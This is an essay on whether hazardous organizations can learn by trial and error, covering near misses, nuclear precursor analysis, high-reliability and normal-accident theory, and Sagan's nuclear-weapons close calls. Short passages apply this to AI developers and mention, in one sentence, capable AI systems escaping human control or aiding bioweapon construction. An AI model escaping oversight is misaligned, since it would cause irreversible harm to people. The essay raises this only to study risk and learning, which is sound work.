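# Learning from Failure When the Worst Failure Is Catastrophic: Limits of Trial and Error in Hazardous Organizations and AI Developers

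## When an organization can learn from its errors and when it cannot

Organizations ordinarily improve by trial and error: they act, observe what goes wrong, and change their practice. Airlines, hospitals, chemical plants and software companies all rely on this method to some degree. It works only if errors occur and someone remains afterwards to apply the lessons. Researchers who study hazardous technologies have therefore argued for decades about whether an organization can become safe by correcting its mistakes when a single mistake could destroy it.

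On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* (Wildavsky, 1979). He rejected the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. The steam engine would not have met that standard. First models are rarely reliable, and fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Guarding against every conceivable evil also uses up the resources that people will need when something unforeseen happens.

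Wildavsky still wanted society to guard in advance against the most likely and most dangerous evils, rather than leave everything to later correction. For those evils, the letter is less reassuring: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left."

### The learning cycle

In their research review *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as learning by turning inferences from history into routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and the shared beliefs that support them. People use a routine more after it has met its target and less after it has missed. The clearest evidence comes from aircraft factories, where the labor cost of the *n*th airframe fell roughly as C₁n⁻ᵃ, with C₁ the cost of the first airframe and *a* a constant. If *a* is 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the labor cost per airframe by about a fifth. But a factory improves this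 way by making nearly the same thing many times, and most of its mistakes do little damage.

The cycle can fail at any of its five steps: act, detect, interpret, change, and remember. Somebody has to notice the error and report it, and then somebody has to work out what caused it. They may get the cause wrong through what Levitt and March call superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have attributed the outcome to the wrong action. An organization that always succeeds is especially prone to this, because success reinforces whatever routines it happened to start with. A plant that has never had a serious accident is in roughly this position, since nearly any practice it follows will seem to work.

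Organizations also have trouble remembering what they have learned. Rule books, training and stories preserve lessons, but knowledge that is seldom used is hard to retrieve, including what staff need to know in a once-in-a-generation emergency.

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, concluded that organizations use less than 10% of what they could learn from incidents. They divided the learning process into eleven steps and four stages, and asked Dutch safety professionals how well their own organizations carried them out. Of 303 respondents in seven sectors, 65% thought their organization investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned remedies well, 51% that it implemented them well, and 38% that it evaluated the results well. Because each stage depends on the one before, the researchers multiplied the four shares, which gives about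 7.6%.

That figure is probably too low. Multiplying in this way assumes that a firm's skill at one stage is unrelated to its skill at the next, but the survey's performance ratings were closely correlated, with a single underlying factor accounting for 70% of their variation. If the same firms do well at every stage, as many as 38% might complete the whole cycle. The ratings are also the opinions of safety staff rather than measurements of accidents. Even at 38%, most organizations would fail at one stage or more. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, treats learning as ineffective unless the organization completes every step, from the first report to the check on whether the remedy worked.

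### Near misses, precursors and catastrophic failures

Organizations that run dangerous technologies try to learn from events less serious than the accident they fear. One such event is a *near miss*, which could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by chance. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood its instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported this, and United warned all its pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which recounts the case, notes that United had no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

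A *precursor* is an event that forms part of a known or suspected path to a larger accident. About eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators for a time misread the signals. A stuck-open valve and the confusion it caused in the control room were also part of the Three Mile Island accident. The term overlaps with *near miss*, which *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the Academy's report, describes as a progression of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. A precursor may be only one event in such a progression. Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, use "near miss" more loosely for unintended deviations with a neutral outcome, which include many slips that never came close to hurting anyone.

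American nuclear regulators have gone furthest in making the idea exact. Under the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculate how likely events reported by plants were to lead to reactor core damage. If equipment was degraded for a time, for instance, they estimate how much this raised the probability of core damage during that period. An increase of at least one in a million makes the event a precursor, and an increase of at least one in a thousand makes it a "significant" one. These calculations require a model of the paths by which a reactor can fail. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that for new or immature technologies, it may be impossible even to define precisely which events people should report.

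Near misses are in some ways easier to learn from than accidents. They happen far more often, do little harm, and usually leave the equipment intact and the witnesses willing to talk. But they are also ambiguous, because the same event is evidence both that something went wrong and that the system coped, and people can reasonably disagree about which matters more.

A *catastrophic failure*, finally, is one so large or irreversible that its cost exceeds the value of any lesson it teaches.

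### What a lesson is worth

Like that definition, the ordinary case for trial and error weighs a loss against the value of a lesson, though usually implicitly. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, the political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) found that incremental decision-making, the practice of proceeding in small steps and correcting each in light of the last, assumes that errors are limited, that they are bearable or reversible, and that the lesson is worth more than the loss.

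An illustration with invented numbers makes the condition easier to see. Suppose that a failure costs C, and that by studying it the organization lowers the chance of failure on each later trial from *p* to *q*. Over N later trials it can expect N(*p* − *q*) fewer failures, so the lesson is worth

N(*p* − *q*)C.

Suppose a failure causes a loss of C, and learning from it lowers the chance of failure in each later trial from *p* = 0.10 to *q* = 0.02. Over N = 50 later trials, the organization avoids four failures on average, so the lesson is worth 4C, four times the original loss. If the original failure ends the series, N = 0 and the lesson is worth nothing.

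C appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. On average, the lesson prevents more loss than the failure caused whenever N(*p* − *q*) is greater than one, which here takes 13 later trials. If all the failures are about equally bad, the size of the loss therefore doesn't determine by itself whether the lesson outweighs it. Size matters mainly because very large losses tend to prevent later trials, by bankrupting the company or leading the government to ban the technology. The comparison also leaves out who bears the loss. People living near a plant may be harmed by a failure that only its owner learns from.

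Learning from a failure is also worth less when failures are rare. Suppose the lesson still cuts the chance of failure by four fifths, but from one in a thousand instead of one in ten. Over the same 50 trials it is now worth only 0.04C, and the organization would need 1,250 trials to make up for the loss from the failure. A rare accident can therefore do more harm than its lesson prevents, even when everyone survives it. Levitt and March similarly argue that organizations have too little experience to learn from when they face many dangers that are each very unlikely. The value falls further when some lessons don't take effect. If only a tenth did, the 4C in the first example would shrink to 0.4C, less than the loss from the failure.

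The formula also explains the appeal of near misses. A near miss that teaches the same lesson provides the same benefit, N(*p* − *q*)C, and the organization loses almost nothing.

"Catastrophic" can mean costly, irreversible, or terminal for the learner. A fire that destroys an insured warehouse is costly, but the owner rebuilds. A death in an airline accident is irreversible, but the airline and its regulator keep operating and can apply what they learn. A failure is terminal when the learner gets no further trials, which depends on who the learner is. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, so it had no further trials, but the operators of other American reactors had many. The official inquiry called for systematic review of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up its precursor program in response.

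After some losses, no wider group remains to carry on in this way. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses "ruin" for problems that carry some probability of unrecoverable loss, such as the extinction of a species. It argues that precaution should be decisive when ruin threatens society as a whole, because even a small risk accumulates when it is repeated. For ordinary harms, people can weigh precaution against other considerations. A 1% chance of ruin sounds tolerable once, but over 100 independent trials the chance rises to about 63%, and with enough trials ruin becomes nearly certain.

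Ruin becomes nearly certain over many trials only if the chance per trial stays constant or falls too slowly. If that chance started at 1% and halved with every trial, the total chance of ruin would never reach 2%, however many trials there were. But the organization would have to lower the chance without experiencing ruin, by learning from theory, simulation, other people's accidents, or its own small failures. The two best-known schools of thought about hazardous organizations disagree mainly about whether it can learn enough from these sources.

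### Two theories of hazardous organizations

High-reliability theory holds that suitable organization and culture can keep hazardous operations nearly free of serious accidents. It grew out of studies of air traffic control, nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which researchers call high-reliability organizations because they run a hazardous technology for a long period with very few serious failures. The political scientist Scott Sagan, a critic of the theory, summarized its central assumption fairly in a passage quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*: "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". Proponents think these organizations learn mostly from small errors, which they actively look for, rather than from catastrophes.

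The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying Three Mile Island. He argued that systems with complex interactions and little slack will sometimes suffer major accidents whatever their managers do. AHRQ (2019), the US government's agency for health care research, describes interactions as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. Little slack, which Perrow called tight coupling, means that a process keeps running once it has started, so people have little time to step in. By "normal" Perrow meant inevitable, not frequent. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* repeats his comparison, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Perrow restated the view in *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*. Later critics of high-reliability theory added that organizations often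 misread or hide their own warnings.

Both schools could accept the arithmetic above. High-reliability theorists think that a well-run organization can find and learn from enough small errors to reduce the chance of a disaster to a very low level and keep it there. Perrow's followers expect the disaster to come from a combination of faults that nobody had thought of. If they are right, fixing each familiar fault helps less than one would hope.

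Companies that develop AI face a version of the same question. They rely largely on iterative deployment, in which they release a system, watch what happens, and use the experience to make the next one safer. For many failures, the assumption that La Porte and Consolini identified clearly holds, since a developer can correct a wrong answer or withdraw a faulty feature, and a great many later uses benefit. But some researchers and developers think that more capable systems could do irreversible harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. After Three Mile Island, the rest of the nuclear industry could still learn from the accident, but in the worst of these AI cases N might be zero for everyone.

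The other term, *p* − *q*, is also uncertain. Developers replace their models often, and a lesson from one may not apply to the next. Levitt and March cautioned that an organization that keeps changing a situation before understanding it is likely to drift at random instead of improving. AI developers also have no settled equivalent of the NRC's calculation, so when a system misbehaves slightly, they may not be able to tell whether the problem is a precursor or only a bug.

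## High-reliability theory: many small lessons and no large errors

La Porte and Consolini, whose 1991 article is one of the main statements of high-reliability theory, thought that the organizations they studied could not risk learning by suffering disasters and correcting the causes. These organizations seek, in the article's words, "trials without errors, lest the next error be the last trial." But they also learn all the time from errors too small to hurt anyone, and the theory depends on their learning enough from these small errors to prevent large ones.

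Whether small lessons prevent large errors depends on how disasters begin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's yearly risk of disaster is 10 in 10,000. If 90% of that risk comes from faults that first show up as small errors, and the staff notice and fix every such fault, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. If only 10% comes from such faults, fixing them all lowers the risk only to 9 in 10,000. High-reliability theorists think the share of risk from such faults is large, at least in well-run organizations, while Perrow thinks it is small in complex systems.

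### The organizations behind the theory

The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where the organizational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the group was troubled by disasters in which organizational processes seemed to have played a part, such as the 1984 chemical release at Bhopal. They looked for organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not, instead of studying the failures. They chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

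The project began with a one-day workshop on the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations came to feel that they faced the same challenges. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because the researchers did not yet know enough about the work to ask good questions, so they relied on intensive case studies instead.

Critics have often complained that nobody agrees on what a high-reliability organization is. In reply, Roberts points to six criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993:

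1. The organization must stay highly reliable or safe if it is to be allowed to go on operating.
2. It must also perform well enough to meet what the public or the economy requires of it.
3. Because errors have such serious consequences, it cannot easily give up a little safety for a little more capacity.
4. It is therefore reluctant to learn its main task by ordinary trial and error, for fear that the first error will be the last trial.
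5. Its technology and surroundings are so complex that it must manage them in real time, while staying flexible enough for events it can foresee only in general terms.
6. If its safety or service slips, people will notice and criticize this almost immediately, and will judge that it has failed.

These criteria describe the demands on an organization, not its record, so a plant could meet all six and still have a terrible accident. Roberts had earlier proposed judging an organization by how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. If that number were in the tens of thousands, the organization would count as highly reliable.

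The test is too easy to pass. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that one can imagine a failure every second of the day in most hazardous work, so an organization could have daily accidents and still qualify. They would rather compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period. They say carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities, though they give no figures. So at least one of the three organizations may have been less safe than the theory's name suggests. But flying from a carrier is exceptionally difficult, and a crew could have a high accident rate while doing the job about as safely as anyone could.

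### How they decide and what they practice

La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and recognized how great the hazard was. They worried about complacency, especially about coming to believe they had prepared for everything.

This combination led them to use three decision strategies at once. They worked out the right action in advance and made it standard procedure for operations they understood well, and used judgment and moved in small steps when they understood an operation less well. Throughout, they watched for surprises and lapses that might grow into a major failure. These strategies support one another, because watchful operators find where procedures don't fit, and cautious steps in less familiar operations provide the experience needed to write better procedures later.

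La Porte and Consolini observed practices that serve the same end. Crews discussed operations immediately afterward, while they still remembered the details. People could report their own mistakes without being blamed, although everyone still took the mistakes seriously. Staff were expected to look for flaws in procedures and propose revisions. In the learning cycle, the debriefings and reports help an organization detect errors it would otherwise never hear about, and the revised procedures help it remember what it learned.

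Roberts lists further characteristics from the early research. In routine periods decisions followed the hierarchy, but in emergencies and at busy times they passed to the people with the most expertise, whatever their rank. Senior managers focused on the larger picture and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Training was continuous. Important safety information went through several channels, and nuclear-powered carriers used twenty different communication devices at the time, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice. Carriers also had a buddy system, in which one crew member watched what another did. At least three people shared control over setting the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft.

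Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor may not order one. This restriction helps explain why the Navy can give the authority so widely, since a false alarm usually leads only to another approach, while a missed warning may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. Delegating a decision is more dangerous when either choice can do serious harm.

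### Weick's substitutes for trial and error

Small errors cannot teach people everything about an accident that has never happened. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, Weick (1987) proposed that organizations learn the rest through imagination, stories, simulations and other people's experience. He started from the idea that technologies had become too complicated for the people running them to anticipate everything that might go wrong. To match that complexity, people needed more ways of noticing trouble and responding to it.

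Of the four substitutes, simulation is the closest to real trial and error. A flight crew can lose both engines in a simulator, crash, and try again. The formula for the value of a lesson, N(*p* − *q*)C, is favorable even for a disaster that would end the series in real life, because the simulated disaster leaves N unchanged. But a simulator contains only the behavior its designers put into it. Practice can greatly improve a crew's response to an engine failure that the engineers understand, but it will not reveal a way of failing that they left out.

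Stories take fewer resources, and Weick thought them especially important. When an experienced air traffic controller tells a newcomer about an afternoon that nearly went wrong, the newcomer learns about the system, the errors that can occur in it, and how somebody dealt with one of them. A story also puts the events in order and explains why people acted as they did at the time, which a rule usually leaves out. Weick also wanted organizations to praise reliability. This matters because nothing happens when controllers do their job well, so managers easily overlook them.

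Dulac and colleagues are unimpressed by the list because it sounds to them like a less rigorous, and so usually less complete, version of the hazard analysis engineers already do, which is a systematic search of a design for ways it could cause harm. They add that some serious accidents have happened because organizations replaced a full hazard analysis with something cheaper and less complete.

They are right that stories are a poor substitute for hazard analysis. But specialists do most of that analysis and record it in a document, while the operator on duty needs to recognize within seconds that something is wrong. Stories and simulator sessions are ways to teach operators what the specialists know, so an organization needs them as well as hazard analysis. Somebody has to be able to imagine a failure before anyone can analyze it, simulate it or tell a story about it. Vicarious experience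 is a partial exception, since another organization may already have suffered a failure that nobody had imagined.

### Getting more from a short history

Organizations that rarely fail also have few serious events to learn from. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described how an organization can make the most of limited experience, either by experiencing a rare event more richly or by simulating experience it has not had.

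An organization can learn many lessons from a single accident if it records more than the outcome. Investigators can also study the dozens of decisions people made, what those people expected at the time, and side effects that had nothing to do with the final damage. They may find, for instance, that the night shift had stopped reading a gauge months earlier, which is worth correcting whether or not it contributed to the accident.

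An organization also learns more from an event when it considers several interpretations. A pilot, a controller and a maintenance manager may explain the same close call in three ways, each suggesting something different to check. If the organization settles early on one official account, it loses the other two, and because such events are rare, it may wait years for another chance to find out which was right.

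The other strategy treats things that did not happen as data. March and his coauthors regarded what happened as one draw from the many things that could have happened, and not necessarily the most informative one. An analyst who counted only crashes would have recorded nothing when the United crew narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles and a disaster when the TWA crew hit it, although the danger was much the same. The record should therefore include near misses as well as accidents, along with hypothetical histories, in which people work out what would have happened if, say, the cloud had been lower or the second pilot less experienced.

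Suppose an airline has never had a collision, but its pilots report 40 dangerously close approaches a year. If analysts judge that one in 400 such approaches would end in a collision, the airline should expect about one collision every ten years. It could have learned far less from its clean record alone. But if the analysts had chosen a ratio of one in 4,000, the airline would expect only one collision in a century from the same reports. The 40 reports are observations, but the ratio comes from a hypothetical history, and an airline that would like to believe it is safe will be tempted to choose the lower ratio.

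March and his coauthors called learning reliable when the members of an organization come to share a stable interpretation of what happened, and valid when that interpretation helps them understand, predict and control their surroundings. (This is not the sense of "reliable" used in high-reliability theory.) People can hardly act together on a lesson they dispute, but agreeing on a lesson does not make it valid. For example, everyone at a company can accept that a pilot's carelessness caused a crash, and the company can retrain its pilots but leave in place the misleading instrument that the next pilot will also misread. Dulac and colleagues think something like this happens often, because investigators tend to settle on a single "root cause", usually a mechanical fault or a human error, and overlook the wider reasons for it.

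The two qualities can also conflict. Collecting many interpretations improves the odds that one of them is right but makes agreement harder. March and colleagues claimed only modest benefits for their methods, which they said did not guarantee consistent agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival. An organization can use all of these methods conscientiously and still learn the wrong lesson from an event, and when serious events are rare, it may have no way to discover the mistake.

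### Nearly full knowledge, ample resources and known success

The three organizations had advantages that many others lack, the most important being how well they understood their technology. La Porte and Consolini remarked that the staff had nearly full technical knowledge of their work. Dulac and colleagues argue that, if so, the researchers had not studied the kind of complex system Perrow was writing about.

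Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, but they still did not fully understand why. At any one time, the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each permitting flight despite a potential problem that nobody had completely resolved. A little over 4,000 components were in the most critical categories, where a failure could mean the loss of the Shuttle, in some cases only if a backup also failed. If NASA had waited for the kind of knowledge carrier crews had, it would never have launched the Shuttle. Dulac and colleagues think most advanced technology is in a similar but less extreme position.

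They also argue that the carriers and air traffic control had little of what Perrow called tight coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, keeps the handoffs between them simple, and holds aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. On this reading, the safety of these systems supports Perrow, who thought loosely coupled systems would be safer.

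The peacetime setting also mattered because the carriers were training when La Porte and Consolini were on board, and in bad weather the captain could cancel flying without great loss. The Navy could also pay for constant training, spare equipment and a second sailor to watch the first. In war, speed and the aims of the larger operation compete with safety. Dulac and colleagues could not find statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war, so any figure for the difference would be a guess. But most organizations exist to do something other than be safe, and in this respect they resemble the Navy at war more than the Navy in training. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave its shuttle staff screensavers that reminded them of a deadline by counting down to a launch needed to complete the International Space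 Station.

Roberts acknowledges that most high-reliability research "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organizations because they already have the quality being explained. Suppose a researcher visits three safe organizations and finds that all of them hold immediate debriefings. To learn whether debriefings make organizations safe, the researcher would also have to check whether organizations that had serious accidents held them.

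Roberts adds that the team knew little about the history of the three organizations, so it probably could not tell which practices still had a purpose. She illustrates this with a probably untrue story about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood with an outstretched arm and a clenched fist. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war recognized the stance as the one used to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had. A researcher who admired the crew might have mistaken this habit for a cause of its success.

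### When every part works and the system fails

A further objection, from Dulac and colleagues, is that a system can be unsafe even when every component is reliable in the engineering sense, meaning likely to do what its specification requires. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander let down its legs, the movement produced a spurious signal, which the software treated as a sign that the craft had landed. The software shut off the engines and the lander crashed. The legs had worked properly and the software had followed its instructions, but the designers had failed to account for how the two would interact.

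The same can happen among people. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, the causes included decisions about the design of the ship, the harbor, the loading of cargo and the timetable. The people who made these decisions did not know how each would affect the others. An organization that teaches everyone to take responsibility for the problems they notice, as the carriers did, may still miss a danger that can only be recognized by someone who knows about all the decisions.

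Duplicating parts or people does little against such dangers, and sometimes it fails even against ordinary faults. On a Lockheed L-1011 flying from Miami, all three engines lost oil pressure at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs in every engine. This was a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Backups can also make people bolder. When the shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, a seal failed in the cold, and so did its backup. According to Dulac and colleagues, managers had approved the launch partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first one failed.

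High-reliability researchers could answer that looking for small errors includes looking for odd interactions between parts that each work correctly. A test of the complete lander might have exposed the false signal. But an organization that counts only broken components and broken rules as errors would not have looked for it, and the word "reliability" may encourage that definition of error.

### How far the objections go

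Dulac and colleagues overstate their case in at least two places. La Porte and Consolini wrote of *nearly* full knowledge, and said that people feared being lulled by it. Dulac and colleagues turn this into "perfect knowledge", and then into a requirement that an organization must meet to count as highly reliable. They also describe the evidence as coming from two carriers, air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid and firefighting teams, which leaves out Diablo Canyon, one of the original three. They are wrong that the researchers studied only simple and loosely coupled systems, because a nuclear reactor is Perrow's own leading example of a complex and tightly coupled one. Diablo Canyon is still weak evidence for the other side, because its two reactors had only begun commercial operation in 1985 and 1986, and a few quiet years at one plant show little about the risk of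 rare accidents.

The theory's best defense is that the organizations had to create these favorable conditions. People had to acquire their nearly full knowledge of air traffic control. Roberts recalls that in the 1930s, controllers followed flights by pushing boat-shaped weights across maps and had no direct radio link to the pilots. All three organizations took many years to reach the performance that the researchers saw. People in the system also designed and maintained the separate sectors and generous distances between aircraft that Dulac and colleagues treat as a reason to discount the success of air traffic control. If an organization can loosen its own coupling and add to its own knowledge, its place in Perrow's categories can change.

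This reply is convincing, but it leaves open how an organization gets from the weights and maps to the later performance. Aviation got there over decades in which aircraft crashed, sometimes killing everyone on board, and the rest of the industry changed the rules. Many people also died while the Navy was learning to land aircraft on carriers. These losses were terrible, but each was limited to a few aircraft or a ship, and there was always another trial. The researchers arrived after most of this had happened. Their observations are good evidence about how an organization can *stay* safe once it understands its technology well, but much weaker evidence about how to reach that point when the early errors could be catastrophic.

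Defenders of the theory can also argue that its practices are useful even to an organization that doesn't fully understand its technology. Weick and Sutcliffe make this case to ordinary companies in *Managing the Unexpected*. They think the constant firefighting that managers say keeps them from strategy may be one of the best investments managers can make, because neglected small problems can grow into a crisis. An organization that understands its technology poorly has even more reason to look for surprises. Dulac and colleagues concede that carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organizations can and should copy many aspects of it.

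Still, the practices are likely to work less well when people know less about the technology they operate. Carrier crews could treat a small deviation as a warning because they knew in detail what a normal landing looked like and how it could go wrong. AI developers could adopt immediate debriefings and blame-free reporting within weeks, at little cost. But they would find it much harder to learn which small errors matter, because they cannot yet explain in detail why their models behave as they do, and they replace the models every few months. Carrier aviation, by contrast, went through only a handful of major changes in about 75 years, including jet aircraft, the angled deck and the steam catapult.

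The practices also require people to report what they see and managers to want to hear it. Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found that even organizations with every reason to be careful often failed at both.

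## The critics: organizations misread and hide their own warnings

Sagan studied American nuclear weapons because he expected high-reliability theory to do well there. The military devoted money, discipline and constant attention to the weapons, its commanders had strong reasons to fear an accidental war, and no weapon had ever produced an unintended nuclear explosion. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) reports a long series of close calls that he found in formerly classified archives.

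The military should have been able to learn from these close calls with little harm, but Sagan objects that organizations often fail to learn from them. In terms of the formula N(*p* − *q*)C, the military had many trials left, but *p* − *q* stayed small. His conference paper *Limits of safety* gives common-cause failures and tight coupling as reasons to expect trouble, and adds that "parochial interests" limit what an organization learns from accidents and near-accidents. These are the interests of a person, an office or a service, such as keeping its budget or a clean record.

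### Four obstacles to learning

Near misses often have ambiguous causes. A component may fail once and then pass every test, or two explanations may fit the same facts. The organization then knows that an error occurred but can't tell what caused it, so any remedy it adopts is partly a guess.

Blame and politics also interfere with interpretation, because some explanations are more welcome than others. An organization can retrain a technician who made a mistake, but blaming the design implicates the senior people who approved it and means paying for a new one. The same pressures can prevent change even when everyone knows the cause. Patrick Lagadec, a French researcher who advised large organizations on crises, describes this in *Learning Processes for Crisis Management in Complex Organizations* (1997). When he proposed that managers review how they had handled a crisis, they called the idea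 interesting but the timing wrong, and the project was shelved. They were happy to rehearse ordinary accidents, but often cancelled or weakened exercises that might expose the organization's own vulnerabilities. Lagadec drew on his consulting work rather than a sample, so his account can't show how common this is.

Faulty reporting from below stops the cycle earlier, at detection. According to Sagan, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana violated safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the violation from higher authorities, who therefore could not correct it. Aircraft carriers had tried to avoid this problem by letting people report their own mistakes without punishment. But the officers at Malmstrom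 had given themselves the power to start a nuclear attack, and probably no service would promise to leave that unpunished.

Secrecy between units can keep an organization from detecting danger even when everybody reports honestly. In *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon quotes an example from Sagan's book. At 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban crisis, the Air Force test-launched an Atlas missile from Vandenberg in California, where crews were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles in the surrounding launchers. Vandenberg staff had scheduled the test before the crisis. Senior officials in Washington did not know about it, though they were worried about how Moscow would read every American move. No single office had both pieces of information, so nobody detected the danger in time. Secrecy also weakens the last step,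 remembering, because a unit can't store a lesson that another unit has classified.

### The Thule bomber accident

On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule Air Base in Greenland. A crew member had put foam cushions over a heating vent. Six of the seven men survived. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

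The bomber was there as a safety measure. Thule had one of the large radars that would give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. If the base went silent, commanders in the United States would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communication link had failed. doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash* recounts that, for this reason, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and missiles, secretly kept a B-52 within sight of the radar from 1961. If contact was lost, the crew could report whether the base was still there.

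Sagan pointed out that this backup could itself have caused a false warning. If the burning aircraft had hit the radar, the base and the bomber would have gone silent together, and commanders would have had what looked like two independent signs of an attack, although one accident had caused both. If a bomb had exploded, they would also have had evidence of a nuclear detonation. Without a bomber overhead, commanders would probably have recognized that silence from Thule was ambiguous.

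The chance of all this was small, because the crew would have had to crash on one particular target, and other radars and an undersea cable might have corrected the mistake. But the flights were meant to reduce the risk of a mistaken war, and for about seven years SAC seems not to have considered that they could also increase it.

SAC knew that bombers on airborne alert could crash. One had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, and another had collided with a tanker over Spain in January 1966. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) notes that the Pentagon stopped flying armed bombers on alert only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro. The government had worried mainly that these accidents would cause contamination or an unintended explosion. Over the following years it made the explosives in its weapons harder to set off, and in 1971 it agreed with the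 Soviet Union to give notice of certain nuclear accidents. These were real improvements, and grounding the armed bombers also ensured that no bomb could fall on the radar. But an organization that removes a danger without recognizing it has no reason to avoid bringing it back, and could station another backup beside the thing it backs up.

### Learning by trial and terror

Sagan's chapter "Learning by Trial and Terror" follows a series of false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980. The critics think organizations fail to learn from near misses, so what happened between alarms is the important part.

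On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), that account was a distortion. NORAD had been testing software on its working warning computer, and a simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists still attributes the alarm to a technician loading a training tape.

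Before anything went wrong, NORAD's staff had seen the danger of running tests on the working system. They had asked for a separate computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. The organization had interpreted the problem correctly but failed to change.

Politics affected what people said about the incident afterward. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that it was extremely dangerous. The United States answered that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that its forces were under "reliable control." American diplomats were trying to persuade European allies to accept new nuclear missiles, and they briefed NATO governments to keep Moscow from casting doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that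 "there is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

On 14 March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that NORAD now had stringent safeguards "to preclude a repetition" of the alarm, though he was still unsure whether people, the computer or both had caused it. A new series of false alerts began eleven weeks later.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, traces this false alert to a faulty computer chip. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. SAC's screens showed two missiles fired from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they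 showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. When SAC called NORAD, the staff there had no sign of any missiles, and they could not see the messages their own equipment was sending.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, different posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers made no sense as an attack. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

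To find the fault, NORAD ran its system again in the same configuration. On 6 June the error came back, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD was now learning by trial and error on the live warning system because it still had no separate system for testing.

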